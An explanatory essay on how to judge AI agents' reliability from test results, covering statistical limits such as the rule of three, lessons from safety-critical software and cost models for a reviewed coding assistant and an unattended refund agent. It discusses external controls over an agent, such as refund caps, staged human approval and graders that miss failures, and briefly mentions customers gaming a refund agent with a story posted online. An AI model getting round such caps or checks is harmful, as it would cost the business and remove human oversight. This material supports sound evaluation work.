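For more precise predictions, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's past results. The classifier estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They tested this on 15 language models and 16,108 questions. Discrimination again measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures.

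| Questions to predict | Discrimination | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to those used for training | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A model's average accuracy has a discrimination of 0.5, equal to chance, because it gives every question the same estimate. The classifier does much better using only pass and fail marks and descriptions of the questions. Evaluators can therefore predict a lot without looking inside a model if they keep the individual results.

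Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting success for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions in the 2025 version correctly, so always predicting success would already have been right 71% of the time for that model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their questions require an agent to interact with an environment, and an agent that takes 50 actions has many more ways to fail than a model that answers one question.

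### Testing on the right work

A success rate is enough to act on if the agent's work will resemble the test tasks, its failures will do little harm or someone will catch them, and the evaluator has run enough tests to rule out a failure rate that the user couldn't tolerate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that test inputs for ordinary software have to be statistically representative of those the program will receive in use. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another.

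Choosing a benchmark by its reputation can lead someone to buy the wrong agent. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared benchmarks for methods meant to stop neural networks from relying on misleading cues. They found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another, and they advise choosing a method by using the benchmark most similar to one's own problem.

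A company with its own records can do better by taking a random sample of last year's faults, restoring the program to its state before each repair, and counting how many the agent fixes. The result should be a reasonable guide to how the agent will do on next year's faults, unless the company moves to a new programming language or the agent may already have seen the repairs.

### How many flawless runs are enough?

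Suppose an agent fails each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who sees no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest p that remains possible satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

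p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To use it, divide 3 by the highest failure rate that would be acceptable.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | About 300 runs |
| 1 in 10,000 runs | About 30,000 runs |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

Perfect results on a few runs are weak evidence. An agent that passes a task 20 times out of 20 could still have a failure rate of up to 14% on that task.

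Even an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in a 300-run test. After one failure, the evaluator needs about 474 runs in total, instead of 300, to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

Evaluators can apply the rule to serious failures alone. An agent may leave a fifth of its repairs unfinished, which is harmless if someone else completes them. If it deletes no data in 3,000 runs, and the logs would reveal a deletion, the evaluator can conclude that it deletes data less than about once in 1,000 runs.

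The runs also have to be independent samples of the work the agent will do, so ten attempts at each of 30 tasks don't count as 300 independent runs.

### The limits of testing for critical software

Littlewood and Strigini cite one catastrophic failure in a billion hours as the limit for civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

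*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with an even stricter requirement, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. With one copy running continuously, the expected wait for a failure would be 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce it to 114 years.

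Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different calculation. They considered an observer who starts with no idea of how reliable a program is and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another t hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. An observer would need to have seen 19,000 hours without a failure to be 95% sure that the next 1,000 will have none.

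Repairing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later repairs improve reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes more testing.

Engineers have also had separate teams write versions of the same program, which then vote on each output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. This is partly because an input that is hard for one team's program tends to be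 hard for another's. Three agents voting on each decision could also fail together, since separately trained Go programs shared the weakness to rings of stones.

Engineers therefore don't rely on testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini describe several other ways to build confidence in a system:

- keep the design simple, and change as little as possible from one trusted version to the next
- prove mathematically that the design has certain properties, such as never issuing a command unless two parts of the system agree
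- put safety-critical functions in small, separate systems that are easier to check
- arrange the larger system so that a software failure doesn't lead to disaster

British nuclear guidelines are an example of the last approach. Engineers were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed, and plants also had separate safety mechanisms.

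*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, that they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made it more important to know whether the test software and the grader could be trusted.

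The same is true of agents. A developer might well run an agent on 30,000 simulated customer requests, but if the grader notices only half of the failures, a run of tests with no detected failures shows a failure rate below about 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000. If the grader always misses one kind of failure, no number of runs will reveal it. Agents also benefit less from the engineers' other methods. A large language model is not a simple design, and retraining it can change its behaviour in many places at once. But a separate safety mechanism can work with any agent.

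### Don't people take examinations too?

We let people drive, practise medicine and fly aircraft after they pass tests, without examining their brains. A defender of success rates could reasonably ask why an AI agent should have to meet a higher standard.

We can learn much more about a person from an examination than whether they can answer its questions, because we already know which abilities people tend to have together. Someone who passes a calculus examination can almost certainly add, so the examiner doesn't need to check. Zhou and colleagues point out that AI systems may solve difficult college-level mathematics problems but struggle with some basic arithmetic. An examiner who made the usual assumptions about people would misjudge what such a system can do.

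We also have long experience of how people who pass a given examination go on to perform. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar argument for software, in which engineers trust a new program because earlier ones built in the same way were reliable. If all n earlier programs succeeded, and the engineers know nothing else, the chance that the next one will succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With ten successes, the formula gives 11/12, or about 92%. It also assumes that the new program is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity. If we applied the formula to ten AI models that passed a test and later worked well, we would have to assume that the eleventh, perhaps trained in a new way, was the same sort of system.

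A model's results on one test still provide some evidence of its other abilities, because scores tend to rise together across models and benchmarks. Evaluators can also give an agent thousands of questions, or the same question 20 times with its memory erased between attempts, which they couldn't do with a person. This testing can replace some of the assumptions that examiners make about people, but only for the situations that evaluators think to test.

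Exams are rarely the only check on people's competence, either. New doctors work under supervision for years after their exams, and a company can supervise a new agent in much the same way.

### A reviewed assistant and an unattended refund agent

How much evidence a company needs depends largely on who sees the agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. Coding assistants became widely used despite their mistakes because a programmer can review the code first. In their example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably the rest of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own.

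Say that a programmer needs 60 minutes to repair a typical fault, or 10 minutes to review an agent's repair. If the repair is bad, the programmer discards it and does the job by hand. With a success rate of s, the average time per fault is

10 + (1 − s) × 60 minutes

At an 80% success rate, the average time per task is 22 minutes, compared with 60 minutes without the assistant. If that rate came from a 100-task test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, which would put the average time between about 17 and 27 minutes. The assistant saves time if it succeeds more than about 17% of the time, so this company can decide on the success rate alone.

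The calculation assumes that the review catches every bad repair. If programmers miss one in ten, 2% of all the agent's repairs will be bad ones that nobody noticed. Rerunning the automated tests isn't enough, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed them.

Now suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds with nobody checking. Each request it handles saves $4 in staff time, and each wrong refund costs $200. If p is the share of the requests it handles that end in a wrong refund, the average gain per handled request is

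$4 − p × $200

The agent loses money if p is above 2%. An agent with an 80% success rate would lose an average of $36 per request if all its failures were wrong refunds. If it passed that 20% of requests to staff at no extra cost, it would save $4 on each of the others, or an average of $3.20 per request. Its success rate doesn't show whether it would issue wrong refunds or pass those requests to staff. Wrong refunds are a realistic concern, because incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for every model that Rabanser and colleagues tested, although the newest models broke far fewer rules overall.

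To keep the average loss from wrong refunds below 20 cents per request, the shop needs p to be below 0.1%, and showing that takes about 3,000 flawless test runs. Even that many might not be enough, because customers can change their behaviour. If someone discovers a story that always gets a refund and posts it online, the requests will no longer resemble the ones in the test.

The shop can reduce the damage without knowing how the agent works. A short program outside the agent could send every refund above $50 to an employee and stop all refunds once the day's total reaches a set limit. A wrong refund would then cost at most $50, which raises the break-even rate from 2% to 8%, and the daily limit would cap the loss even if thousands of people used the same trick. Programmers can check this program thoroughly because it only has to compare and add amounts of money.

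The shop could also start by having the agent propose refunds for staff to approve. At 1,000 requests a day, a month of this would provide 30,000 runs on real requests. If staff checked carefully and found no wrong refunds, the shop could conclude that the agent's rate of wrong refunds was below about 1 in 10,000 for requests like these. It would have to restart the count if it replaced the model or changed the harness, because the earlier runs would have tested a different agent.
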